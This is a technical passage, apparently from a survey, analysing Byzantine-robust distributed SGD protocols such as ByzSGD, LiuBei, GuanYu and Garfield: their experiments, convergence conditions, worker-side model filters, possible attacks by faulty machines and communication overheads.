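The experiments used up to 20 workers and, in the main tests, up to six servers. The default task was the image classification task used for GuanYu. When every machine was honest, ByzSGD's final accuracy was about 5% lower than ordinary TensorFlow's. This gap was larger with 100 images per batch than with 250.

The likely cause is MDA, which discards gradients even when no one is attacking. In one configuration, ByzSGD was set to tolerate five Byzantine workers out of 20 on an asynchronous network. With that setting, a server that waits for 15 gradients averages only ten of them. If MDA chose those ten at random, their average would be about 1.4 times as noisy as the average of all 20. Smaller batches make each gradient noisier, so losing half of them matters more.

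Later measurements fit this explanation. *Garfield* reports that protecting against Byzantine machines reduces accuracy by up to 10%, while protecting against crashes alone does not reduce it. A system that only has to survive crashes can safely average every gradient it receives.

### Attacks by workers

To test Byzantine workers, El-Mhamdi and colleagues used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, at the strength that did the most damage. They tried it with two attackers among 18 workers, three among 21, and four and then eight among 20. With eight attackers, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 67% without an attack.

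They conclude that the attack has a clear effect once more than 20% of the workers are Byzantine. But the only test above 20% was at 40%, so damage could begin anywhere in between. This range matters because it includes the asynchronous protocol's limit of six Byzantine workers out of 20. Eight out of 20 exceeds that limit and is allowed only in the synchronous version, which requires $n_w \geq 2f_w+1$. The drop to 40% therefore does not contradict the asynchronous guarantee, but no test shows how well the asynchronous version works with five or six attackers.

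Larger batches made training more robust. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared batches of 100, 250, 500 and 2,000 images with the share of attackers at its maximum. The noise in each gradient falls by a factor of about 4.5 from the smallest batch to the largest, so the result supports the idea that the attack works because gradient noise hides it. However, larger batches also require more computation per step.

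The ByzSGD paper describes no run in which Byzantine workers sent different gradients to different servers. This attack makes honest servers drift most and is the main reason for the gather phase.

### Attacks by a server

The tests of a Byzantine server used one bad server and four kinds of behaviour:

- **Reversed:** it sent the correct model multiplied by a negative number.
- **Partial drop:** it set a random 10% of the parameters to zero.
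- **Random:** it replaced all the parameters with random numbers.
- **LIE:** it multiplied every parameter by 1.035, an idea borrowed from *A Little Is Enough*.

Training reached a high accuracy in all four cases. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis had already reported the same four tests in November 2019 for LiuBei, their synchronous protocol, with one bad server out of four, whereas ByzSGD's condition calls for five servers. In the synchronous protocols, a worker usually takes a model from one server and tests it with filters, so success there is evidence for the filters and not for the medians. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not say which version of ByzSGD they attacked.

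Even the asynchronous version would easily survive these attacks as long as the honest servers' models stay close together. A demanding test would therefore have Byzantine workers drive those models apart while a Byzantine server exploits the gap. ByzSGD's threat model allows this combination, but the experiments did not include it.

Another set of runs used ten servers and set the protocol to tolerate zero, one, two or three Byzantine ones. The setting did not change how many steps training needed. No server misbehaved, so these runs show how preparing for an attack affects training but do not test whether training survives one. The last setting also violates the protocol's requirements. Tolerating three Byzantine servers requires a quorum of at least eight models, which takes at least eleven servers, because with ten a machine can count on only seven replies.

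### What happened when T changed

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared values of $T$ from 1 to 333. Without an attack, $T$ made almost no difference to accuracy after a given number of steps, because the honest servers' models hardly drifted. Larger values shortened training time by reducing communication.

The differences appeared when a Byzantine machine used the reversed attack. Gathering after every step slowed training but gave the steadiest results, especially near the end. With larger $T$, accuracy fluctuated more as the model approached a minimum. All the runs still converged, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute to keeping $T$ within its limit of 333.

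The runs cannot confirm that explanation, because none of them exceeded the limit. A run with $T=1{,}000$, or one in which the servers never gathered, would have shown whether the limit matters in practice, provided it also included equivocating workers. Without them, the models might stay close together even with no gather phase.

### Whether the noise was small enough for MDA

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state MDA's condition on the noise in honest gradients as

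$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the noise}}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|} \;<\; \frac{n_w-f_w}{2f_w}.$$

In the same measurements that ruled out Multi-Krum, batches of 32 and 128 images both satisfied this condition with one Byzantine worker. With five Byzantine workers, even a batch of 256 did not satisfy it.

Later papers use a stricter condition. Guerraoui and colleagues and *Garfield* both replace the 2 in the denominator with $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.8$. On an asynchronous network, each server also combines only a quorum of gradients, which lowers the limit further. For 18 workers, the largest permitted ratios are:

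| Version of the condition | One Byzantine worker | Five Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| As in the ByzSGD paper | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| With the stricter constant | 6.0 | 0.92 |
| Also with a quorum of $n_w-f_w$ gradients | 5.7 | 0.57 |

The positive result for one Byzantine worker still holds after these corrections. The measured ratio was below 8.5 with 32 images per batch, and quadrupling the batch halves the noise. With 128 images, the ratio should therefore be below about 4.3, which meets the strictest version.

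For five Byzantine workers, the corrections widen the shortfall. The ratio was above 1.3 with 256 images per batch, so lowering it to 0.57 would take more than 1,300. The main accuracy tests used batches of 100 or 250 images, so the tests set to tolerate five or eight Byzantine workers did not meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. Their results show how well the protocol worked in those runs, but the proof does not cover them.

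El-Mhamdi and colleagues blame the same shortfall for the drop to 40% accuracy under attack. With eight Byzantine workers out of 20, their version of the condition limits the ratio to 0.75, a stricter limit than the one a batch of 256 had already failed to meet.

In this setup, the measurements support MDA's guarantee for one Byzantine worker in 18, or about 6%, while the protocol's claimed tolerance is one-third. El-Mhamdi and colleagues did not publish measurements for two, three or four Byzantine workers. The result for one covers only the first 100 steps, and the condition is hardest to satisfy late in training.

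## Workers that test the models they are sent

A worker that takes the median of several servers' models does not have to judge each one, but it relies on an honest majority and has to fetch several full models at every step. On a synchronous network, a worker can instead fetch one model from one server and test whether an honest server could have produced it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis introduced this approach with LiuBei in November 2019, and the synchronous version of ByzSGD adopted it. It saves messages, but the worker's protection then depends on how well its tests detect bad models.

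### Predict, fetch and test

The servers work as in asynchronous ByzSGD, except that they wait for every worker until a deadline. Between gather phases, worker $j$ does the following:

1. It starts with the last model it accepted, $\theta_t$, and the gradient $g_t$ that it computed there and sent to the servers.
2. While the servers combine the gradients, it predicts the next model from its own gradient alone: $\hat\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t g_t$.
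3. It fetches a model $\theta_{t+1}^{(i)}$ from one server $i$ and computes a new gradient $g_{t+1}$ there.
4. It applies two tests. If the model passes both, the worker sends $g_{t+1}$ to all the servers. If not, it discards the model and asks the next server.

Each worker begins with a randomly chosen server and moves on to the next one at every step. In a gather phase, it skips the tests, fetches a model from every server and combines the models. ByzSGD combines them by taking the median, while LiuBei averages, for each parameter, the $n_{ps}-f_{ps}$ values closest to the median.

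According to El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, a worker never needs more than $f_{ps}+1$ models per step, because at most $f_{ps}$ servers can send it false ones. This is true only if models from honest servers always pass the test. The worker also has to compute an extra gradient for every failed test.

### The two tests

The first test, the Lipschitz filter, looks for abrupt changes in the gradient. The worker computes

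$$k = \frac{\|g_{t+1}-g_t\|}{\|\hat\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|}$$

and accepts the model if $k$ is no higher than the $(n_{ps}-f_{ps})/n_{ps}$ quantile of its own earlier values of $k$. With four servers, one of them Byzantine, this is the 75th percentile.

The idea comes from Kardam (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018, *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*), in which a single trusted server tests the gradients that workers send. LiuBei reverses the roles, so workers test the models that servers send.

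The second test, which ByzSGD calls the outliers filter and LiuBei the models filter, limits the distance between the fetched model and the prediction:

$$\|\hat\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}^{(i)}\| \;<\; \eta\,\|g\|\left(\frac{(3T+2)(n_w-f_w)}{4f_w} + 2\big((t-1) \bmod T\big)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ and $g$ are presumably the learning rate and the worker's gradient at the latest gather phase. Both papers give them the index $T\cdot(t \bmod T)$, which usually refers to a step that has not happened yet. The expression in the large brackets is a number of gradient steps, each of length $\eta\|g\|$.

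### Why one test is not enough

An example with one parameter $\theta$ and no sampling noise shows what each test misses. Suppose the loss has two valleys of the same shape, a good one at 0 and a worse one at 100. The gradient is $\theta$ near the first valley and $\theta-100$ near the second. The learning rate is 0.001, and a worker whose model is at 10 predicts that the next model will be at 9.99. All its earlier values of $k$ were 1, and the distance test currently allows a distance of 3.75, or 375 gradient steps.

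| Model received | Gradient there | $k$ | Distance from prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 (honest) | 9.99 | 1 | 0 | passes both |
| 109.99 | 9.99 | 1 | 100 | fails the distance test only |
| 12.99 | 12.99 | 299 | 3 | fails the Lipschitz test only |

The Lipschitz test cannot detect that the model at 109.99 is in the wrong valley, because the slope there is the same. The model at 12.99 is close enough to pass the distance test, although it lies uphill from the worker's current model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the same two reasons for combining the tests.

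### How loose the distance test is

The figure of 375 steps comes from the settings of ByzSGD's experiments. With $T=333$ and 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, the limit just after a gather phase is

$$\frac{(3\cdot333+2)(20-8)}{4\cdot 8} = \frac{1001\cdot 12}{32} \approx 375.$$

The limit grows by two at each step and reaches about 1,037 just before the next gather phase. Even its initial value is more than a quarter of the roughly 1,400 steps in a whole training run.

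Nearly all of the initial 375 allows for the distance between honest servers just after a gather phase, when their models should be closest together. The possible difference between MDA's result and the worker's own gradient adds only 0.75.

A Byzantine server can send bad models without exceeding this limit. If gradients keep roughly the same length, it can keep sending the model from the last gather phase, because honest training moves at most 332 steps away from that model before the next gather phase. It can also train backwards by adding gradients instead of subtracting them. After $t$ steps, its model and an honest one are at most about $2t$ steps apart, which is within the limit of $375+2(t-1)$.

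However, each step is short, so a model hundreds of steps away may still have a similar gradient. The experiments' settings imply that $\eta l$ is about 0.001, so moving the model by one gradient step changes the true gradient by at most about 0.001 times the length of $g$. The table applies this bound to the whole limit.

| Byzantine workers out of 20 | Distance limit, in gradient steps | Largest change in the true gradient, relative to $\|g\|$ |
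|---|---|---|
| 8 | 375 to 1,037 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| 5 | 751 to 1,413 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 4,755 to 5,417 | 4.8 to 5.4 |

If the true gradient is as long as $g$, a change below 1 still leaves it pointing broadly downhill, but a larger change can reverse it. In practice, a change below 1 may also reverse it, because noise usually makes $g$ longer than the true gradient.

Oddly, the test becomes looser when the designer expects fewer Byzantine workers, because of the factor $(n_w-f_w)/f_w$, which also appears in MDA's condition on gradient noise. The distance test therefore allows for as much noise as MDA could withstand, even when the gradients are less noisy.

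Between gather phases, a false model can influence the honest servers only through the gradients that workers compute from it. If false models pass the tests, MDA can receive more distorted gradients than it tolerates, as it would in GuanYu without the workers' median. With one Byzantine server out of four and eight Byzantine workers out of 20, about three honest workers would send distorted gradients at each step, in addition to the eight bad gradients from Byzantine workers. The tests limit how distorted those three gradients can be, but ByzSGD's proof assumes that every accepted model is legitimate.

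### Noise hides the change that the Lipschitz test looks for

Without sampling noise, the Lipschitz test would be much stricter than the distance test. In the example above, the Lipschitz test allowed the gradient to change by only 0.1% of its length. But workers compute $g_t$ and $g_{t+1}$ on different mini-batches, so the two gradients would differ even if the model had not changed.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured noise more than 1.3 times as large as the true gradient, even with batches of 256 images. At a ratio of exactly 1.3, two honest gradients computed at the same model typically differ by about 1.1 times the length of either one. The model's movement changes the gradient by only about 0.001 times that length. In this setting $k$ is therefore about 1,100 times the Lipschitz constant and almost entirely measures noise. A worker could remove most of the noise by computing both gradients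 on the same mini-batch, but this would require an extra gradient per step.

A limit of 1.1 allows a model at which the gradient almost vanishes, because a drop from $g_t$ to zero is a change of exactly 1.0. Damaskinos and colleagues identified the corresponding attack on Kardam, in which inputs pass the filter but don't move the model, as the best one available. El-Mhamdi and colleagues likewise describe the worst attack on their filter as a model that looks legitimate but produces a gradient too small to make progress.

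This attack does more damage than one wasted step because the denominator of $k$ is the length of the worker's own predicted step, $\eta_t\|g_t\|$. Suppose a worker accepts a false model whose gradient is a hundredth of the usual length. The worker's next predicted step is then just as short, so an honest model produces a $k$ about 100 times too high. The worker rejects every honest model until it returns to the Byzantine server, which can send another false model of the same kind.

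This could continue until the next gather phase. Since the rotation takes every worker to the Byzantine server within four steps, all the honest workers could be trapped this way and send gradients close to zero. The attack requires a model that has a tiny gradient and also passes the distance test, and whether one exists depends on the loss. Judging by the table above, such a model could be close enough to pass from the start of a scatter phase when the protocol is set for one Byzantine worker, but only near the end when it is set for eight.

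### Why the test needs more than $3f_{ps}$ servers

On a synchronous network, a worker can take a reliable median with only $2f_{ps}+1$ servers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues require more than $3f_{ps}$ for the Lipschitz filter. By their reasoning, the filter accepts on average $n_{ps}-f_{ps}$ of every $n_{ps}$ models. If the Byzantine servers craft all their models to pass, the accepted models include $f_{ps}$ false ones and only $n_{ps}-2f_{ps}$ honest ones. The honest ones are in the majority if

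$$n_{ps}-2f_{ps} > f_{ps} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n_{ps}>3f_{ps}.$$

With four servers, one of them Byzantine, two of every three accepted models are honest, compared with one of every two if there were only three servers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues present the additional servers as the tradeoff for not contacting every server at every step.

An honest majority gives less protection when workers test models than when they take a median. A median combines honest and false models in the same step, so a majority of honest models can limit the effect of the false ones. A worker that tests models uses one at a time. If it accepts a false model, the honest models it accepts before and after do not correct the gradient it computes at the false one.

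### A history that attackers can fill

Kardam takes its quantile over the latest values from all $n$ workers. At most $f$ of these values can come from Byzantine workers, so the threshold always lies between two honest values. A LiuBei or ByzSGD worker instead takes the quantile over its own past values, and nothing limits what share of them comes from false models.

Suppose one of four servers is Byzantine and always sends models that pass with a very low $k$. Suppose also that the worker records every $k$ it computes, and that honest values fluctuate without a trend. The low values fill more than a quarter of the history and lower the threshold, so the worker rejects about 35% of honest models. After each rejection it tries the next server, which may be the Byzantine one, so it uses a false model in about 38% of steps, although only 25% of the servers are Byzantine.

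Recording only accepted values would be worse. Each new value would lie at or below the current threshold, so the threshold could only fall. Even without an attack, the worker would reject more and more honest models.

Kardam has a second filter, which limits how often the server accepts gradients from the same few workers. It guarantees that at least $f+1$ of any $2f+1$ gradients accepted in a row come from honest workers. LiuBei and ByzSGD rely on rotation instead, which does not guarantee this when workers reject honest models and move on.

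### What the tests assume about data and timing

A worker can predict the next model well from its own gradient only if that gradient resembles those of the other workers. Suppose one worker is a hospital, and the model already fits its patients well. Its gradient is small, so the hospital predicts almost no movement, while the other hospitals' gradients move the model a normal distance. The hospital's $k$ is then high, and it may reject honest models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave non-i.i.d. data as an open question.

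The tests also assume that an honest server uses the worker's gradient in its update, which is why they need a synchronous network. Even on such a network, MDA may discard the gradient. When it is set to tolerate eight Byzantine workers out of 20, it leaves out eight gradients at every step.

LiuBei's workers also treat a server that misses the deadline as crashed, which exposes them to the delay attack that Castro and Liskov warned about.

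The convergence proof for synchronous ByzSGD does not resolve these problems. It is circular because it relies on the workers' gradients shrinking to zero to show that the honest servers' models come together, and then uses this agreement to prove that the gradient of the loss shrinks to zero. Sampling noise also generally keeps the workers' gradients from shrinking to zero.

### How often the tests reject honest models

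El-Mhamdi and colleagues counted how many honest models the workers had wrongly rejected after 500 steps, with one Byzantine server out of four in the attack runs:

| Attack by the server | Honest models wrongly rejected, as a share of all models sent |
|---|---|
| None | under 1% |
| Reversed model | up to 25% |
| Partial drop, random or LIE | at most 3.5% |

The reversed attack caused the most rejections when scatter phases lasted 50 steps or more. In LiuBei's experiments with the same four attacks, no false model passed both tests, although some passed one. But none of these attacks was designed to pass the tests, and an attacker who knows the formulas could search for a model that passes both.

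The rate of under 1% is hard to reconcile with the published Lipschitz test. According to the papers' analysis, the test accepts three of every four models on average, so it should reject about 25% even when every server is honest. The rejection rate could be lower if $k$ fell steadily during training, because new values would then nearly always be below most of the old ones. But when noise dominates, $k$ is roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, so it should rise as the learning rate falls. The software may have used a more lenient rule than the one in the papers. Either way, these results are weak evidence for the test as published.

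Yang and Li (2020) independently tested Kardam's original Lipschitz filter in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*. They trained an image classifier with 30 workers, three of which reversed their gradients and made them ten times as long. With Kardam set to expect three Byzantine workers, the filter rejected 41.0% of the honest gradients and 40.3% of the Byzantine ones. Setting Kardam to expect eight or 14 changed the rates but did not help the filter tell the two groups apart, and training failed to converge in every case.

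*Zeno++* (2019), another asynchronous method, criticises Kardam for assuming a much weaker attacker than usual. Neither result applies directly to LiuBei, whose workers test models on a synchronous network. But Yang and Li's experiment shows that a limit on gradient changes can fail even against a crude attack.

### Other tests of received models

*Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data* (February 2019) used a worker's own model as the reference before LiuBei did. Its workers exchange models directly, and each of the $N$ workers keeps the $N-p-1$ models closest to its own, where $p$ is the largest number of Byzantine workers. This rule needs no distance limit, but a worker has to receive many models before it can rank them.

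BALANCE, the method in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), is closer to LiuBei's second test. Each participant measures the distance between its own model and each neighbour's, and accepts or rejects each neighbour's model separately. The participant compares against a model it trained itself, whereas a LiuBei worker predicts from the last model a server sent it, which may have been false.

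*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) also has a worker test the one model it receives, but to protect the worker's private data. A malicious server can alter a model so that the resulting gradient reveals individual training examples. The paper's detector statistically analyses the model's parameters before the worker trains on it, so the worker does not compute a gradient for a suspicious model.

They also examine an earlier test, the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio. For each layer, it divides the length of the largest single-example gradient by the summed lengths of the others in the batch. If four examples have gradients of length 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 3. This is above the warning level of 1 and suggests that one example dominates. Wang and Li found that the ratio stayed near zero under an attack that exposes many examples at once, even though the altered parameters followed an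 obvious pattern.

Another attack, SEER, trains the false model to keep this ratio low, and can still recover an image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li argue that such attacks are much less effective in realistic federated learning, partly because workers there usually take several training steps before sending an update. ByzSGD's workers lack this protection because they send every server the gradient from a single step.

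## What the protection costs in messages, time and machines

Replicating the server adds network traffic, machines and computation, and sometimes another round of waiting in every training step. These overheads grow at different rates. With six servers, GuanYu sends almost seven times as many large messages as a single-server system, but a step need not take seven times as long.

### Full-size messages in one step

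Nearly all the traffic in training consists of models and gradients. Each contains one number per parameter, so they are the same size: 6.7 megabytes for the main model in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments. The table counts these messages for 18 workers and six servers. It includes messages that arrive after a quorum is complete, because they also use the network, but leaves out short requests.

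| Design | Messages per step | With 18 workers and 6 servers | Data per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted server | $2n_w$ | 36 | 241 MB |
| GuanYu | $2n_wn_{ps}+n_{ps}(n_{ps}-1)$ | 246 | 1,648 MB |
| Asynchronous ByzSGD | $2n_wn_{ps}$ | 216 | 1,447 MB |
| Synchronous ByzSGD | $n_w(n_{ps}+1)$ | 126 | 844 MB |

GuanYu's 246 messages are 108 models sent to workers, 108 gradients sent to servers and 30 models exchanged among the servers. Asynchronous ByzSGD sends those last 30 messages (201 MB) only in a gather phase. In the synchronous version, each worker also normally fetches one model instead of six, which removes another 90 messages and leaves 126 if every model passes the worker's tests. In a gather phase, the workers fetch a model from every server, so that step takes 246 messages, as in GuanYu.

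El-Mhamdi and colleagues give ByzSGD's traffic as $O(dn_wn_{ps})$ when gather phases are very rare and $O(dn_{ps}(n_w+n_{ps}))$ when they are frequent. Big-O notation shows how traffic grows but ignores constant factors, so it does not distinguish 216 messages from 126.

The counts also show that long scatter phases save few messages. If the servers of asynchronous ByzSGD gathered every ten steps, they would average 219 messages per step. Gathering every 333 steps, as in the experiments, lowers the average only to 216.1. The same change would lower the synchronous version's average from 138 to 126.4. The servers could therefore gather far more often than in the experiments, leaving much less time for drift, with little extra traffic.

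### Which links carry the extra load

The time a step takes depends on the busiest link, and replication adds little traffic to the links that were already the busiest. The table shows how many full-size messages each machine sends and receives.

| Design | Each server sends / receives | Each worker sends / receives |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server | 18 / 18 | 1 / 1 |
| GuanYu | 23 / 23 | 6 / 6 |
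| Asynchronous ByzSGD | 18 / 18 | 6 / 6 |
| Synchronous ByzSGD | 3 (on average) / 18 | 6 / 1 |

Suppose every machine has a connection of 10 gigabits per second in each direction. A single server needs about 0.1 seconds to send 18 models and another 0.1 seconds to receive 18 gradients. In asynchronous ByzSGD, six servers do this in parallel, so the minimum is still about 0.2 seconds. The workers' links carry six times as much as with a single server, but six messages take only 0.03 seconds. GuanYu's exchange among the servers adds 0.03 seconds. Synchronous ByzSGD could be faster than the single server, at about 0.11 seconds, because each server sends so few models.

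This calculation assumes that the network between the machines can carry all the traffic at once. It also assumes that workers have fast connections, which is reasonable in a data centre but not for hospitals or bank branches on the ordinary internet. If the workers' connections run at 100 megabits per second, each message takes 0.54 seconds. Transfers then take each worker 1.1 seconds per step with one server, 6.4 seconds with asynchronous ByzSGD and 3.8 seconds with the synchronous version.

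In asynchronous ByzSGD, the workers' links become the bottleneck when their speed is less than $n_{ps}/n_w$ (one-third in this example) times that of the servers' links. If the workers' links are very slow, elapsed time grows sixfold.

### Machines, rounds and computation

Comparing the protocols with six servers each hides part of the difference, because they need different numbers of servers for the same protection. LiuBei needs the fewest, at $3f_{ps}+1$. With 18 workers, the smallest permitted systems compare as follows:

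| Byzantine servers tolerated | GuanYu | Asynchronous ByzSGD | LiuBei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 servers, 246 messages | 5 servers, 180 messages | 4 servers, 90 messages |
| 2 | 9 servers, 396 messages | 8 servers, 288 messages | 7 servers, 144 messages |
| 3 | 12 servers, 564 messages | 11 servers, 396 messages | 10 servers, 198 messages |

Each further Byzantine server costs three more machines. They do not speed up training, since every server repeats the same aggregation.

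The number of rounds affects running time separately from the number of messages, because each round waits for the slowest machine in a quorum. GuanYu's exchange among the servers adds one round to every step. If a message takes at least 50 milliseconds to arrive, these exchanges add at least 70 seconds to a run of 1,400 steps, even if the model is tiny. ByzSGD's five gather phases add about a quarter of a second in total.

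MDA's search takes little computation beyond calculating the distances between gradients. With 18 gradients, five of them possibly Byzantine, there are 8,568 subsets of 13 to check, but a server can calculate the distance between each pair of gradients once and then look it up. There are 153 pairs, and with 1.76 million parameters, their distances require about 269 million subtractions. Checking all the subsets then takes at most 670,000 lookups. On an asynchronous network, a server that waits for only 13 gradients has 1,287 subsets to check.

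The search becomes impractical in larger systems. With 40 gradients, 13 of them possibly Byzantine, there are about 12 billion subsets. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the computational complexity of MDA as $O\big(\binom{n_w}{f_w}+n_w^2d\big)$ and argue that the exponential term matters little because the network is the bottleneck. That holds for their 20 workers but would not hold for 40 with this proportion possibly Byzantine.

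Measurements in *Garfield* agree with this for small systems. On two graphics processors (GPUs), averaging fewer than 15 vectors of ten million entries took about 8 milliseconds, and computing the median took about as long. MDA's time grew only with the square of the number of inputs, because the tests were too small for the number of subsets to matter.

### The published overheads of GuanYu, LiuBei and ByzSGD

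The three protocols' papers report several overheads that look comparable but measure different things.

| Protocol | Reported figure | Quantity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuanYu | up to 33% slower | training speed | the same software without protection |
| LiuBei | about 24% overhead | time to reach a given accuracy | TensorFlow |
| LiuBei | about 70% gain | updates per second | GuanYu |
| ByzSGD | about 32% overhead | time to reach 60% accuracy | TensorFlow |
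| ByzSGD, synchronous | 24–176% overhead | updates per second | TensorFlow |
| ByzSGD, asynchronous | 28–220% overhead | updates per second | TensorFlow |
| ByzSGD, synchronous | up to 70% gain | updates per second | asynchronous ByzSGD |

GuanYu's 33% slowdown and ByzSGD's 32% are nearly equal only by coincidence. GuanYu's figure is relative to its own unprotected version, which was much slower than ordinary TensorFlow. If that version took twice as long as TensorFlow, for instance, GuanYu could take up to 2.66 times as long. This baseline separates the time added by the protocol from the time added by the software around it, but someone deciding whether to replace TensorFlow has to count both.

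The 32% overhead for ByzSGD comes from a run with 250 images per batch. TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, so the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 354 seconds. The overhead depends on the accuracy target, and would be infinite for a target close to TensorFlow's final accuracy, because ByzSGD's final accuracy was lower.

Throughput is the number of updates per second, regardless of their quality. An overhead of 220% presumably refers to the extra time per update, since throughput cannot fall by more than 100%. On that reading, each update takes 3.2 times as long as in TensorFlow, which leaves 31% of the throughput. An overhead of 28%, the low end of the same range, leaves 78%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the same ranges in the 2022 journal version, for which they also built ByzSGD on PyTorch, another machine learning framework.

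The ends of the two ranges cannot be paired either. If the 70% gain and the ranges come from the same runs, the model with that gain had a synchronous overhead of at most 88%, because $3.2/1.7\approx1.88$. The synchronous overhead of 176% must then come from another model, where synchrony increased throughput by at most 16%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that the gain was larger for large models, where sending fewer messages avoids more data transfer.

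El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis compared LiuBei with GuanYu using 20 workers, with four servers for LiuBei and five for GuanYu. By the formulas above, LiuBei sent 100 full-size messages per step and GuanYu sent 220. LiuBei's 70% gain in throughput is plausible given that it sent less than half as many messages, but it achieves this gain only by relying on a deadline.

Setting a protocol to tolerate more Byzantine machines can make it faster or slower. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that asynchronous ByzSGD waits for more replies when the setting is lower, which slows it down. Yet in their runs with ten servers, a higher setting took slightly longer. Both comparisons keep the number of machines fixed, so neither accounts for the machines a designer would have to add for real protection.

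The timing runs of LiuBei and ByzSGD also involved no attack. An attack can add messages and computation to the synchronous version by causing workers to reject models. Under the reversed attack, wrongly rejected honest models made up as much as 25% of all models sent. If workers also rejected another 25% from the Byzantine server, only half the models would pass. Each worker would then fetch two models and compute two gradients per step instead of one. With 18 workers and four servers, the number of messages would rise only from 90 to 108.

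### One system with one, several or no servers

*Garfield*, a 2021 conference paper, avoids some of these problems by running different designs on the same library. It compares a single trusted server with a robust aggregation rule, several servers that may be Byzantine, and a design without servers in which every machine trains and aggregates. Another baseline replicates the server to tolerate only crashes. Its servers average the gradients, and each worker fetches the model from one server, switching to the next if that server stops responding.

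The tests on ordinary processors (CPUs) used TensorFlow with 18 workers, three of them possibly Byzantine, and six servers, one of them possibly Byzantine. The GPU tests used PyTorch with ten workers and three servers, and again allowed for three Byzantine workers and one Byzantine server. No machine misbehaved during the speed measurements. The slowdowns relative to the unprotected framework range over models of different sizes:

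| Design | Slowdown on CPUs | Slowdown on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server | 69–492% | 5–219% |
| Several servers, crashes only | 83–537% | 7–286% |
| Several servers, possibly Byzantine | 88–544% | 14–292% |
| No server | 161–1,135% | 24–429% |

Most of the slowdown on CPUs already occurs with one trusted server, so replication cannot be its cause. *Garfield* gives up TensorFlow's highly optimised communication to prevent machines from accessing each other's memory, and therefore has to convert every model and gradient between formats. Protection against Byzantine servers adds comparatively little, with an overhead of at most 42% on CPUs and 22% on GPUs over protection against crashes. *Garfield* reports a 53% overhead for tolerating Byzantine servers compared with using a single trusted server.

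Comparing the two columns does not isolate the effect of using a GPU, because the GPU tests also used fewer machines, a different framework and a different aggregation rule. They assumed a synchronous network too, which requires fewer servers.

A breakdown of one CPU test supports the argument about links. The test used ResNet-50, an 89.8-megabyte model, and computing the gradients took about 1.6 seconds per step in every design. Compared with a single trusted server, tolerating Byzantine servers increased communication time by 42%, while the number of full-size messages increased by 583%, from 36 to 246, using the count for GuanYu, which has the same three exchanges. Communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead and robust aggregation for less than 11%.

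*Garfield* also varied one quantity at a time:

- **More workers:** the designs with servers processed more batches per second, and their slowdown relative to the unprotected framework stayed almost constant. The design without servers did not scale, because its number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines.
- **More Byzantine workers, with the total fixed:** throughput hardly changed, because the same machines sent the same messages.
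- **More Byzantine servers:** throughput fell, because each one requires additional servers. Tolerating the first cost 33%, and the total drop stayed below 50%.
- **Larger models:** the relative overhead grew at first and then levelled off once communication dominated, since every design's traffic is proportional to the size of the model.

If the last result extends to larger models, the relative overhead of replication will not increase as models grow. But the largest model tested had 129 million parameters, and the absolute overhead keeps growing with model size.

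### One message for a model with billions of parameters

A model with eight billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, the precision used for the figures above. Sending one message over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 26 seconds. A server needs nearly eight minutes to receive 18 gradients and the same time to send 18 models. Over 1,400 steps, transfers alone would take about 15 days, whether there is one server or six.

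GuanYu would move 7.9 terabytes per step. Each server would also need 576 gigabytes to store the 18 gradients, more than twice the memory of the machines in the experiments. A worker on a good home connection of 500 megabits per second would need 8.5 minutes per message. Its transfers would take 17 minutes per step with one server and an hour and 42 minutes with six. Halving the precision would halve these figures, but they would still be far too high.

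ByzSGD's scatter phases save only the messages between servers, which are 30 of GuanYu's 246. The other 216 remain in every step. Reducing that traffic requires workers to communicate less often or send smaller messages.

### Fewer exchanges between workers and servers

In federated learning, workers commonly take several training steps before sending an update. If they take 30 steps between exchanges, even GuanYu's 246 messages average only 8.2 per step. But honest workers' models diverge between exchanges, especially if their data differ, which makes harmful updates from Byzantine workers harder to distinguish from honest ones.

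Recent work combines local steps with protection against Byzantine workers, but not against Byzantine servers. *Bant* (2025) extends its analysis to workers that take a fixed number of local steps between communications, and finds that convergence worsens in proportion to that number. Its server still initiates the aggregation. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), a single server sends the model to a random group of workers each round, and only workers can be malicious.

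With several servers, the workers would also start from slightly different points. ByzSGD's contraction proof would have to cover the drift during the local steps as well as the drift between servers.

### Smaller messages

A worker can shorten its messages by sending only $k$ of its gradient's $d$ entries, but this creates a problem for robust aggregation if every worker chooses different entries. Suppose each of 18 workers sends a random 1%. The server then receives no value for most entries and usually only one value for each of the rest. That value may come from a Byzantine worker, and the server has no honest majority to rely on. If all the workers send the same 1%, the server receives 18 values for each of those entries and can combine them robustly.

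In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), the server chooses which entries the workers send. The proof requires a learning rate of at most

$$\eta \leq \frac{k/d}{23{,}200\,l}.$$

Sending 1% of the entries therefore lowers the permitted rate by a factor of 100. In the worst case, training could take 100 times as many steps, which would cancel the saving. As with ByzSGD's own bounds, training may work well at much higher rates than the proof permits.

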